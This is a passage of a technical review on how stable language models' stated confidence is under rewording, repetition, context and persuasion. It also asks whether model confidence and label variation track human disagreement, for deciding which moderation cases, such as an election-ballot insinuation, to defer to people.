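A model that reports 90% confidence in every case has a robustness and stability of 1 and no threshold crossings, but its confidence is useless for deciding which cases to defer. Many small models come close to this, as their near-constant confidences described earlier show. Reports should therefore always give within-item spread alongside the spread across cases and some measure of whether the confidence score responds to the answer.

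For a post with two possible labels, a simple version of the sensitivity test is to ask the model how confident it is that "take down" is right and then, in a new conversation, how confident it is that "leave up" is right. The two numbers should add up to about 1. If the model answers 0.9 both times, its stated confidence hardly depends on the label.

None of the three measures needs a correct answer, so they can be used on contested posts, which may not have one. Xia and colleagues did not try this; they used factual questions in English with short answers. Most of the models they tested date from late 2024 and are well behind current ones. The study also excluded agreement among repeated answers as a confidence method, because the measures themselves rely on repeated answers. Its figures for stated confidence are good evidence that confidence can be steady even when it does not depend on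 the answer, but weak evidence of how steady a 2026 model's confidence would be on an insinuation about ballots.

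## How far confidence moves when the case does not change

Suppose a model's confidence in the ballot post drops from 0.85 to 0.78 after someone rewords the prompt. The post may be contested, or rewording might cause a similar drop on any post. Telling which requires knowing how much confidence changes on uncontested cases. Most experiments on this use factual questions with known answers, and each varies something that shouldn't matter.

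### Rewording the question about confidence

Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions. They checked every apparent error by hand and dropped one question because its answer was disputed. For the other 99, they kept each model's answer fixed and asked the model, in a separate call, how likely that answer was to be right. They then asked again in two equivalent ways, once with a paraphrase that used a scale from 0 to 100 and once with a reversed question about how likely the answer was to be wrong.

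| Model | New wording | Average change | Changed by 0.2 or more | Crossed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Reversed | 0.043 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reversed | 0.066 | 7.1% | 6.1% |

No wording was clearly best. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, but both new wordings lowered Sonnet's, from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. The models made only nine and eight errors, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

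The experiment did not rerun the original wording, which would have shown how much confidence changes with no rewording. This matters less for DeepSeek, which ran at temperature 0, than for Sonnet, whose interface doesn't allow users to set the temperature. Some of Sonnet's changes may just be variation between runs.

Calibration also depended on when the model gave its confidence. DeepSeek was well calibrated when it gave its confidence with its answer, with an ECE of 0.03. It was underconfident when asked afterwards, with an average confidence of 0.78, an accuracy of 0.91 and an ECE of 0.13. A threshold chosen for confidence scores given with the answer would therefore be wrong for scores given afterwards, and vice versa.

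Xia (2026), in *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, also concludes that confidence estimates are often unstable when the prompt changes. In the robustness tests described earlier, which she ran with colleagues, rewording the confidence question produced an average standard deviation of 0.087. If readings are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, two of them differ on average by

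$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma$$

This gives about 0.10, slightly above the largest average change that Meyer and colleagues found.

### Repeating the same request

Running a whole test again usually produces almost the same total score. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran project management exam questions five times with each combination of model and prompt. The standard deviation of the total score was between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points, and Gemini 3 Flash had the steadiest total. On programming problems, however, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* found that Gemini 3 Flash's results depended more on the run than those of any other model in its main comparison. The tasks differ, so the findings don't contradict each other, but a model's total can stay steady while its answers on single cases change. For example, if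 a moderation model switches five posts from "take down" to "leave up" and five others the opposite way, its removal rate stays the same.

Repeated answers differ more when there are more possible answers, so a ranking has much more room to vary than a choice between "take down" and "leave up". In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), models ranked items by a measured quantity, such as how strongly materials stick. Only 27 of 261 pairs of repeated runs produced identical rankings, and no group of ten or more items came out in the same order every time.

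The customer-feedback study by Bagal and colleagues shows how much fixed categories can help. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to find the main themes in 1,000 customer comments, ten times for each of three questions. They measured instability with theme churn, which is 0 if two runs return the same themes and 1 if they have none in common:

$$\text{churn} = 1 - \frac{2M}{K_1 + K_2}$$

$K_1$ and $K_2$ are the numbers of themes in the two runs, and $M$ is the number they share. Two lists of five themes with one in common have a churn of 0.8. The model's average churn was 0.765 when it read the comments from scratch each time, and 0.104 when it worked from a stored set of themes with every comment already labelled. Much of that drop comes from looking up old judgments instead of making new ones, so it doesn't show that the model would label the same comment the same way twice.

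Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the variation. Bagal and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 in which hosted models gave different outputs to identical requests at settings that should have been deterministic. One cause is the rounding differences described in the previous section. Stated confidence may vary less than other outputs. In the stability tests of Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, the standard deviation of stated confidence was 0.02 or less on both question sets shown earlier when the repeated answers had the same meaning.

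Repeating a question also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Meyer and colleagues asked each trivia question three more times and checked whether the new answers matched the original. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers repeated the mistake. These are too few errors to estimate the rate precisely (the 95% interval for four out of nine is about 14% to 79%), but they show that full agreement does not guarantee a right answer.

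### Rewording the case

Paraphrasing a question can change the answer itself. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. Human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset, had exactly the same meaning.

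Rewording the questions typically changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but results on single questions were much less steady. For up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. In up to 47% of the sets of wordings, at least two wordings led to different results. On one set of factual questions, Qwen 3 1.7B, a small open model, was equally accurate with the original wording and with the majority result, though the two disagreed on 23% of the questions.

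Some of these disagreements offset each other in the accuracy score, as when the model loses one right answer and gains another. Others don't affect accuracy, because the factual tests also counted a change from a wrong answer to no answer as a disagreement. The models always chose the most probable token, so sampling cannot explain the changes, although rounding differences on the hosted models may account for a few. Larger models were steadier. GPT-4.1's result on the original wording differed from the majority on 3% of school mathematics problems and 14% of hard factual questions.

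Whether a model answers at all also depends on the prompt. Faghih and colleagues had seven models paraphrase each factual question before answering it, and report that six of them then gave more right answers. But some models also attempted far more questions. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%. If declining to answer counts as a simple form of deferral, the new prompt removed most of GPT-3.5's deferrals.

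Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, ran a larger test with older models. They gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. On average, a model gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Steadier models tended to be more accurate among those with more than 15 billion parameters (correlation 0.79), but less accurate among smaller ones (−0.51).

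The negative correlation probably arises because some models chose the same option number for every question, which would make their answers perfectly steady whatever the question. Six of the models had almost identical accuracy on every benchmark, close to the 25% expected from guessing, as they would if they answered this way.

Neither study measured confidence, but a changed answer shifts the signed score a lot. If a model switches from "yes, 90%" to "no, 90%" on one case in ten and nothing else changes, the score changes by 0.08 on average, about as much as Meyer and colleagues found with the answers held fixed.

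### Adding neutral context

A moderation model often sees a post with other text around it, such as the rest of a thread. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested whether irrelevant context changes a model's answers, and whether such changes reveal errors. They put a sentence before each question that had to be on the same topic but not help with the answer or hint at it. For example, they added that an artist might release a record in any year before asking which record a singer released in 2019.

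Their measure, cross-contextual consistency (C3), compares 30 answers to the plain question with 30 answers given after such sentences:

$$\text{C3}(x) = 1 - D\big(P(Y \mid x),\ P^{\mathcal{E}}(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $P(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution of answers to question $x$, $P^{\mathcal{E}}(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution with the added sentences, and $D$ is a distance between 0 and 1. A C3 of 1 means the added sentences made no difference. The table shows how well C3 and two other signals separated right from wrong answers (AUROC), averaged over 16 models.

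| Task | C3 | Agreement among repeated answers | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| School statistics | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Long factual texts | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Programming | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Short factual questions | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

C3 did best on all six tasks, but its lead over plain repetition was as small as 0.015 on long factual texts, and it takes 60 calls per case. Agreement across paraphrases of the question did slightly worse than plain repetition throughout.

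Stated confidence was close to useless in Wu and colleagues' tests, but Meyer and colleagues found it much better than agreement, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 against 0.77 and 0.79. This could be because Meyer and colleagues tested two recent models on trivia, while Wu and colleagues averaged over 16 models and a wider range of tasks. It could also be because Meyer and colleagues used only three extra answers, which limited their agreement score to four possible values. It therefore makes sense to compare the two signals on the model and cases they will be used for.

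Neutral context for the ballot post would be harder to find. "Counties often count ballots for several days after an election" is true and on topic, but it suggests that late ballots are normal and makes the post look more like an insinuation. A model that changed its answer after reading that sentence might be responding sensibly.

### Arguing with the model

Persuasion changes the conversation but not the case. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models yes/no questions about general facts, medical research and veiled hate speech, then argued for the wrong answer for up to four rounds. GPT-4o wrote the arguments, which used repetition, logic, and appeals to credibility and emotion. After each round, the researchers used a separate prompt to ask the model for its answer.

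The models varied widely in how well they resisted pressure to abandon a right answer. GPT-4o-mini avoided being talked out of one on 84% of the general questions and 43% of the medical ones, while Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, did so on 4% and 2%. In a second experiment, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. When an answer later changed, confidence started at an average of 4.2 and fell from round to round before the change, whereas it stayed high when the answer held. Falling confidence could therefore be a warning that a model is about to change its answer, at least under this kind of pressure.

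Asking the models to state their confidence made them easier to persuade in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. With the basic arguments, GPT-4o-mini's resistance on hate speech fell from 88% to 62%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 61% to 5%. Llama 3.2 3B mostly became more resistant, as did Mistral 7B on the factual and medical questions. Part of that improvement could come from the measure, which divides the number of right answers that turn wrong by the total number of questions. A model that starts with fewer right answers has fewer to lose, so it scores as more resistant.

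Huang and colleagues suggest that stating a confidence may expose hidden doubt, that the number may have little connection to what the model represents internally, or that producing it may interfere with keeping to an answer. They tested none of these explanations. The models they studied were already behind the frontier when the study appeared. They also kept only questions on which GPT-4o was at least 95% confident, which removed 44% of the hate-speech cases. The results therefore apply to cases on which GPT-4o was already confident, and models might be even less steady on contested ones.

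In moderation systems that let users contest decisions about their posts, an appeal that adds no new facts could still lower the model's confidence or reverse its decision. Running the appeal through the model in a separate call and comparing the result with the original score would at least make the change visible.

### Longer reasoning

Many reasoning models let the user set how long they think. Faghih and colleagues found in their paraphrase tests that long reasoning made the Qwen 3 models more accurate and more consistent across wordings, although many answers still changed. But Lunardi and colleagues found that asking older models for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote lowered consistency by about 7%.

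Reasoning may have a worse effect on confidence. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Experts had rated their confidence in each sentence from "low" to "very high", and the model had to guess the rating. With no reasoning, its guesses were 6% too high on average. With 384 tokens of reasoning, they were 21% too high. On a similar task about causes of cancer, the excess rose from 16% to 36%.

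More reasoning didn't make the guesses more accurate either. Accuracy on the climate sentences rose from 42% to 45% with a little reasoning, fell to 36% at 768 tokens, and returned to 42% at the maximum of 24,576 tokens. Web search raised it to 88%, but the search could have found the IPCC report itself, where the rating is printed after the sentence.

These ratings are the experts' confidence in a claim, not the model's confidence in its own answer, and the experiment tested only one model across the full range of reasoning lengths. Still, it shows that reasoning can raise judgments of certainty, which is a reason to recheck a moderation system's threshold whenever the reasoning setting changes.

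### Why stated confidence moves

The best-documented pattern is that models tend to give round numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a confidence from 0 to 100 on about 3,100 questions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini gave exactly 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found the same pattern in machine translation, where two models gave only multiples of 0.1.

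Round numbers can make a model's confidence look steadier than it is, because a small change inside the model often leaves its stated confidence at 90. When the stated number does change, it jumps by 5 or 10 points. Round numbers also make the exact choice of threshold matter more. Llama 4 Maverick answered exactly 90 on 36% of the questions, so changing the rule for when a system acts alone from "at 90 or above" to "above 90" would change what happens to all of those cases.

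A different scale can move the converted score even if the model repeats the same number. When Dai and Wang offered a scale from 60 to 100, the models' replies stayed clustered near the top. A reply of 90 converts to 0.90 on the usual scale, but on this one it converts to

$$\frac{90 - 60}{100 - 60} = 0.75$$

A confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked best in the tests. Every model's confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better on this scale than on the usual one. The tests used temperature 0 and did not examine repeated runs, so the link between round numbers and changes from run to run is an inference.

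Another explanation is that models learn to express confidence as a style of speech, from texts that sound sure or unsure. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tested this on models with public training data. For each answer, they found ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence level and the model's reply. They then estimated which texts influenced the stated confidence more by comparing how training on each text would change the model with how training on the model's reply would change it.

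Texts about the subject won 44% of their comparisons for OLMo2 13B (0.78 wins per loss) but 59% for OLMo2 7B (1.42 wins per loss). The study acknowledges that its estimates for single texts are noisy, and leaving the confidence number out of the calculation barely changed the ratios. The method therefore can't show why a model said 90 instead of 70. The Gemma experiments described earlier traced much of the model's confidence to internal activity just after the answer, which also counts against the idea that confidence is only a manner of speaking.

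*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) searched for the components inside a model that inflate its stated confidence. When the search was repeated in Qwen 2.5 3B with three other wordings of the confidence question, six to eight of the ten most important components stayed the same. This is consistent with overconfidence having a common source that the wording partly modifies, but the evidence comes from one small model.

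Sampling noise is the simplest explanation for these changes in confidence. It must contribute whenever the temperature is above 0, but it can't explain the large effects of wording at temperature 0, such as DeepSeek's average change of 0.084.

### The size of an ordinary change

On clear factual questions, rewording the confidence question changes the model's stated confidence by about 0.04 to 0.10 on average, and repeating the same prompt seems to change it much less. A drop from 0.85 to 0.78 on the ballot post is therefore ordinary. Changes of 0.2 or more are less common; Meyer and colleagues saw them on 4% to 9% of answers.

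The share of cases that cross a threshold is harder to estimate precisely. With 99 questions, the 95% interval is about 2% to 10% for the lowest rate in that experiment and 5% to 16% for the highest. The rate also depends on how many scores lie near the threshold, so it doesn't apply to another model or threshold. If 6% of clear posts and 12% of political posts cross the threshold, a study needs about 350 posts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

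## Whether confidence falls where people disagree

Confidence is useful for deferral only if the model is less confident, or less steady, on cases that divide people, like the ballot post, which split the invented panel of ten moderators six to four. Several studies have tested this by giving the same texts to people and to models. Their results depend on whether they measured disagreement between models, changes in one model's label, or the confidence a model states.

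### Fourteen political coding tasks

Political scientists often sort thousands of speeches or documents into categories using a codebook, a set of written rules for applying a label. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, drew 100 random texts from each of 14 published studies that did this. For each study they chose one yes/no question, such as whether a campaign message is negative or whether a passage from a parliamentary speech uses emotive rhetoric. They included one deliberately hard case, a study of whether speeches at the United Nations treat climate change as a security issue, a concept that models have probably seen little of in training.

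Thirteen models coded the texts, from Mistral 7B, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The three researchers, who are doctoral students in political science, coded all 1,400 texts themselves with the same codebooks and without discussing difficult cases. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

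An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three coders' α ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where two coders gave the same label to only 53% of the texts. A low α doesn't always mean frequent disagreement. On whether a text concerns commercial issues, the coders agreed 90% of the time but had an α of only 0.37, because "yes" was rare and people who nearly always answer "no" will agree on most texts by chance.

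The models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. In the seven studies where the coders' α was above 0.4, it averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the coders averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The coders had no training or practice round, so a professional team would probably have set a higher standard of agreement. For three of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues could compare their labels with the original annotators' labels, and found no more disagreement than they had among themselves.

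### Disagreement between models

To measure disagreement among the models, they used the Gini impurity. If $p_i$ is the share of the 13 models that answer "yes" for text $i$, then

$$\text{Gini}_i = 2p_i(1-p_i)$$

Gini impurity is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the 13 models' labels, with the first put back before the second draw, are different. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. If nine of the 13 models took the ballot post down and four left it up, the post's Gini impurity would be 2 × 9/13 × 4/13, or 0.43. The table shows the averages for texts on which the three coders were unanimous and texts on which they split.

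| Studies | Coders unanimous | Coders split |
|---|---|---|
| Human α above 0.4 | 0.075 (565 texts) | 0.250 (135 texts) |
| Human α below 0.4 | 0.085 (440 texts) | 0.239 (260 texts) |

The models disagreed about three times as much on the texts that split the coders as on the texts they agreed on. The true difference is probably larger, because three coders are too few to identify every contested text. If 60% of careful people would answer "yes" to a text and 40% "no", three of them will all agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), so some contested texts must have been counted as unanimous.

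But even on the split texts, the models disagreed only moderately. The average Gini impurities in the table are slightly below 0.26, the value when two of 13 models dissent. Based on the published figures, two coders in the less reliable studies gave different labels to 25% of the texts, while two models did so on only about 15%. In the more reliable studies, the rates were 13% for coders and 12% for models. The models therefore agreed with each other more than people did on the tasks where people agreed least. This could be because the coders made more careless mistakes, or because the models learned similar habits from similar training texts. If the models share habits, agreement among them is weaker evidence that a text is clear than agreement among people.

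Specialists also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. For two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues asked five political scientists who work on the subject to code 20 texts, the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Pairs of experts gave the same label 93% of the time on the first ten texts and 60% on the others, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. The samples are small and leave out texts with intermediate levels of model agreement.

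In a larger test, 165 online workers coded texts chosen in the same way from all 14 studies. Their disagreement, measured by the Gini impurity of their labels, rose from 0.24 on the texts where the models agreed most to 0.38 on those where the models agreed least. The workers disagreed a good deal even on easy texts, which suggests that much of their disagreement came from inattention. They also agreed less with the three coders than the models did, with an average α of 0.20 compared with 0.33.

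The study tested six features that a simple filter might use to find contested texts, including text length, rare words, hedges such as "perhaps", unclear pronouns and spelling errors. Only length predicted disagreement among the coders, and none of the six clearly predicted disagreement among the models. A better explanation is that ambiguity depends on how a text relates to the rule. In one contested passage, a member of parliament thanks a colleague for her campaign. The language is simple, but the codebook doesn't settle whether routine courtesy counts as emotive rhetoric. The ballot post is contested for a similar reason.

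### Asking one model again

Most moderation systems use one model rather than 13, so two further tests examined whether a single model changes its label more often on texts the coders disagreed about. Both tests used seven open models.

In one test, Nakamura and colleagues switched six parts of the prompt on and off, including the definition of the concept, the classification rules and the request to reason step by step. This gave 2⁶ = 64 prompts, and they calculated the Gini impurity of the 64 labels that each model gave to each text. In the other test, they ran every text ten times at temperature 1 and counted the texts whose label changed at least once. The table shows the prompt test results for the seven more reliable studies and the repeated-run results for all 14.

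| Model | 64 prompts, coders unanimous | 64 prompts, coders split | Label changed in ten runs, coders unanimous | Label changed in ten runs, coders split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.041 | 0.165 | 11% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.084 | 0.181 | 13% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.037 | 0.135 | 1% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.053 | 0.161 | 2% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.072 | 0.137 | 2% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.058 | 0.157 | 1% | 2% |
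| Mistral 7B | 0.186 | 0.173 | 12% | 15% |

Changing the prompt affected labels more on contested texts than on texts the coders agreed on in six of the seven models, and the less reliable studies showed the same pattern. The exception, Mistral 7B, often changed its labels on all kinds of text. Repeating the same prompt produced a clear difference between the two groups of texts only in GPT-OSS, Llama and the larger Qwen. The smaller Qwen's labels varied three times as much across prompts on the contested texts as on the others, but only 2% of texts in either group changed label when the prompt was repeated. This is how a model would behave if it were nearly certain of "yes" under one prompt and nearly certain of "no" under another.

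Some of the difference comes from the design of the prompt test. The 64 prompts are not equivalent in the sense used earlier, because leaving out the classification rules changes the judgment being requested. Without the rules, the model has to guess where the boundary lies, which matters most for texts close to it. The test shows that results for contested texts depend more on what the prompt contains, but not necessarily that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning would identify those texts.

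Repeated runs are much more useful for deferral with some models than with others. If the rates in the table apply to all 1,400 texts, a rule that sends reviewers every text whose label changed between runs would select about 273 texts for GPT-OSS. Coders would have disagreed on about 160 of these (59%), compared with 28% of a random selection. The rule would still miss about 235 texts on which coders disagreed. For Gemma 3 27B, it would select only about 17 texts and miss 98% of those on which coders disagreed.

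These experiments recorded the models' labels but not their stated confidence, so they can't show what confidence the models would have reported. A model that chooses a label with a probability of 0.9 has a 65% chance of giving a different one at least once in ten runs. Gemma 3 27B changed its label on only 2% of the contested texts, so its probability of choosing the same label must have been close to 1 on nearly all of them.

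### A clearer codebook

If the rule causes part of the disagreement, a better rule should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on one of the 14 studies, which was about advice to leaders in international crises. Coders in that study decided whether a passage concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Nakamura's team rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit statements of what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. The same coders and models then coded the same 100 texts again.

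Agreement among the three coders rose from an α of about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and the smaller Qwen did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too hard for them to follow.

The human result probably overstates the effect of the codebook, because the coders rewrote it themselves and discussing the rules may have brought their views together in ways the text doesn't capture. This can't explain why the online workers also agreed more with one another under the new codebook, since they saw only the written rules. Their average Gini impurity was 0.42 among 10 workers with the old codebook and 0.29 among 12 with the new one. Their agreement with the coders rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance. The evidence comes from a single coding task, but it suggests that much of the disagreement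 there was about the rule and not the passages.

The equivalent for the ballot post would be a sentence in the policy stating whether an insinuation counts as a claim. Most of the ten moderators might then agree, whichever answer the policy gave. But higher agreement doesn't guarantee a better rule. Nakamura and colleagues point out that coding every unclear text as "no" also raises agreement, but can make the labels a worse measure of the concept.

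Where ambiguity remains, they propose reporting a range instead of forcing each text into a category. Let $A_i$ be 1 if text $i$ is ambiguous and 0 if it isn't, and let $\hat{Y}_i$ be its label, with 1 for "yes". The share of "yes" among $N$ texts then lies between

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-A_i)\hat{Y}_i \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[(1-A_i)\hat{Y}_i + A_i\right]$$

The lower limit counts every ambiguous text as "no" and the upper limit counts every one as "yes". If 20 of 100 posts are ambiguous and 30 of the other 80 break the rule, the share of violations is between 30% and 50%. This range gives a researcher an honest estimate of how common violations are, but a platform still has to decide what to do with each of the 20 posts.

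### Ambiguous items with unanimous answers

Steady labels on contested texts are not unique to political coding. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models whether pieces of code were ready for use, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. There were 63 test items, and Temkit had designed a third of them to be borderline. Each model first judged each item ten times at temperature 1, with no earlier messages in the conversation. The variation in its answers was measured by the binary entropy

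$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of "yes" answers. $H$ is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if they split evenly.

The entropy was 0, meaning the model gave the same answer each time the question was repeated, in 79% of observations of ambiguous items and 92% of observations of clear items. An observation is one item given to one model under one of the later test conditions. The models therefore varied their answers more often on ambiguous items, but in roughly four out of five observations of these items, repeating the question did not reveal the ambiguity.

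Some of those items may not have been ambiguous. Five outside annotators sorted the 63 items, and a majority classed 10 of the 21 borderline ones as clear. Steady answers are desirable on those ten, so the 79% figure probably makes the models look less sensitive to ambiguity than they were.

The main experiment placed 5 to 50 judgments in the conversation before the test item, with answers that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. Temkit found that this history had about twice as strong an effect on the items where a model's answers had varied most (a standardised effect of 0.36) as on those where they had been unanimous (0.15). The direction of the effect is less certain. The study describes an overall pull toward "no", but by its own definition of the score, the average shift was toward "yes" after all three kinds of history. Token probabilities, which Temkit measured for two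 models, also moved toward "yes".

One of the comments was "The government is lying to us about this. Wake up people!" With no earlier messages, GPT-4.1 Nano labeled it inappropriate in all ten runs. After ten earlier judgments, most of them "no", it labeled the same comment appropriate in all ten runs. The agreement score would have been 1.0 both times, even though the answers were opposite. This was one of the most extreme results and came from one of the smaller models, but it shows that ten identical answers can depend on something all the runs share. Judging each post in a new conversation removes the influence of earlier judgments.

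### Whether uncertainty scores still predict errors

One way to test an uncertainty score is to check whether it still separates right answers from wrong ones when a question is ambiguous. Goloburda and colleagues found that 16 confidence methods all did this less well on ambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, reached a similar conclusion with six scores calculated from token probabilities and repeated answers. One of their datasets accepts both "anagram" and "dyslexia" as answers to the question of what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word.

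One of the six scores was semantic entropy, which measures how evenly sampled answers are spread across different meanings. The error rate rose with semantic entropy on questions with little ambiguity, but on highly ambiguous questions it was similar whether semantic entropy was low or high.

The scores were also poor at separating ambiguous from unambiguous questions, with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B on that dataset. Classifiers that used the model's internal state reached 0.71 and 0.73, so the model represents some information about ambiguity that barely affects how much its answers vary. On a small set of yes/no questions with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages, the classifiers reached only 0.49 and 0.60. Those questions are closer to disputed political claims than a question about anagrams is.

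Staliūnaitė and colleagues then used an estimate of ambiguity to interpret the uncertainty scores. They trained one error predictor, $E_u$, on unambiguous questions and another, $E_a$, on ambiguous ones. If $\hat{a}$ is the estimated probability that a question is ambiguous and $x$ stands for its uncertainty scores, the combined prediction is

$$\hat{c} = (1-\hat{a})\,E_u(x) + \hat{a}\,E_a(x)$$

The same uncertainty score can therefore mean different things for clear and ambiguous questions. Adding information about ambiguity improved error prediction by more than 10 points for some scores, on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect.

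These results apply only partly to deferral. In question answering, any accepted answer counts as right, so a model that alternates between the accepted answers "anagram" and "dyslexia" is never wrong, and its high uncertainty is a false alarm. But a platform has to either take the ballot post down or leave it up. If a model alternates between the two because the post is contested, that is a good reason to involve a person, even if each answer is defensible. A score can therefore be poor at predicting errors and still be useful for finding contested cases. A team has to decide which of these its system needs before comparing scores.

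Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, dropped the idea of a right answer and compared uncertainty directly with the human split. They chose 38 opinion questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, each answered by at least 5,000 people. They then tested eight measures of uncertainty on open Llama and Mistral models. Among those that resembled the human split was top-k entropy, which covers only the $k$ most probable next tokens, here ten:

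$$\text{KE} = -\sum_{v \in V_k} P(v)\log P(v)$$

Here $V_k$ is the set of those tokens and $P(v)$ the probability of token $v$. Measures that compare several variants of the same model also did well. However, the match depended on model size, and some of the strongest measures matched people less closely in larger models. Combining several measures reduced this problem.

This result comes from only 38 questions and older models, so it doesn't establish which measure a current system should use. The questions were also about opinions, and trained moderators applying a rule may not disagree in the same way the public does.

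### Confidence and decisiveness

People's confidence does not necessarily show whether others agree with them either. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 people in the United States each rate six news articles for four kinds of bias, on a scale from 1 to 6, and give their confidence in each rating from 1 to 7. More confident people gave more extreme ratings, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.45 across the four kinds of bias. The researchers conclude that confidence reflects how decisive a person is, not how far others agree.

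The link between confidence and extreme ratings is well supported, but the claim about agreement is more of an interpretation. Only 15% of the article-definition pairs had more than one rater, and the analysis doesn't directly relate confidence to agreement on those pairs. Still, a review team with five moderators should not assume that the other four would agree with the most confident one.

The same study gives more direct evidence about models' stated confidence than the coding and AMEL experiments, which recorded only answers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models rated 300 articles under 24 definitions of bias and stated their confidence each time. For linguistic bias, one definition covered slanted word choice, another covered grammar that obscures who did what, and a third covered demeaning labels. Switching between these three changed the average human rating by up to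 0.84 points and the average model rating by 1.08 to 1.47 points, depending on the model. For three of the four kinds of bias, articles rated near the middle of the scale were the most affected.

The models' stated confidence varied much less than people's, with a standard deviation between 0.69 and 0.94, compared with 1.56 for people. Wessel and colleagues call the models' confidence "near-constant", which is a little strong, since it varied about half as much as people's. They conclude that the models' ratings changed without any signal of uncertainty.

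That would be a fault only if the models' confidence should have been lower. Each request contained a single definition, and a model can reasonably have high confidence that an article contains few demeaning labels under one definition and that its word choice is slanted under another. Confidence under one definition can't show whether the rating would change under another. A stricter test would hold the definition fixed and check whether confidence falls on borderline articles. The overall spread of confidence doesn't show this.

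The effect of the definitions also helps explain the codebook experiment. Longer versions of a definition, with more explanation and examples of the same concept, made almost no difference to people's ratings and raised α among people using the same definition only from 0.35 to 0.40. The new codebook in the political study was longer too, but it also specified which texts to include and exclude. A moderation policy therefore needs a decision about insinuations, because ten more examples of obvious election lies are unlikely to make it much clearer.

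### Disagreement, sampling spread and stated confidence

These findings can look contradictory. Models disagree with each other on contested texts, yet many of them give the same label in every run. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Let $p_m$ be the probability that model $m$ answers "take down" on a given run, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average over all the models. Then

$$2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} 2p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{variation within models}} + \underbrace{2\,\text{Var}(p_m)}_{\text{differences between models}}$$

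where $M$ is the number of models. The left side is the chance that two answers differ when each comes from a randomly chosen model. Repeated runs of one model reveal only its own part of the variation within models.

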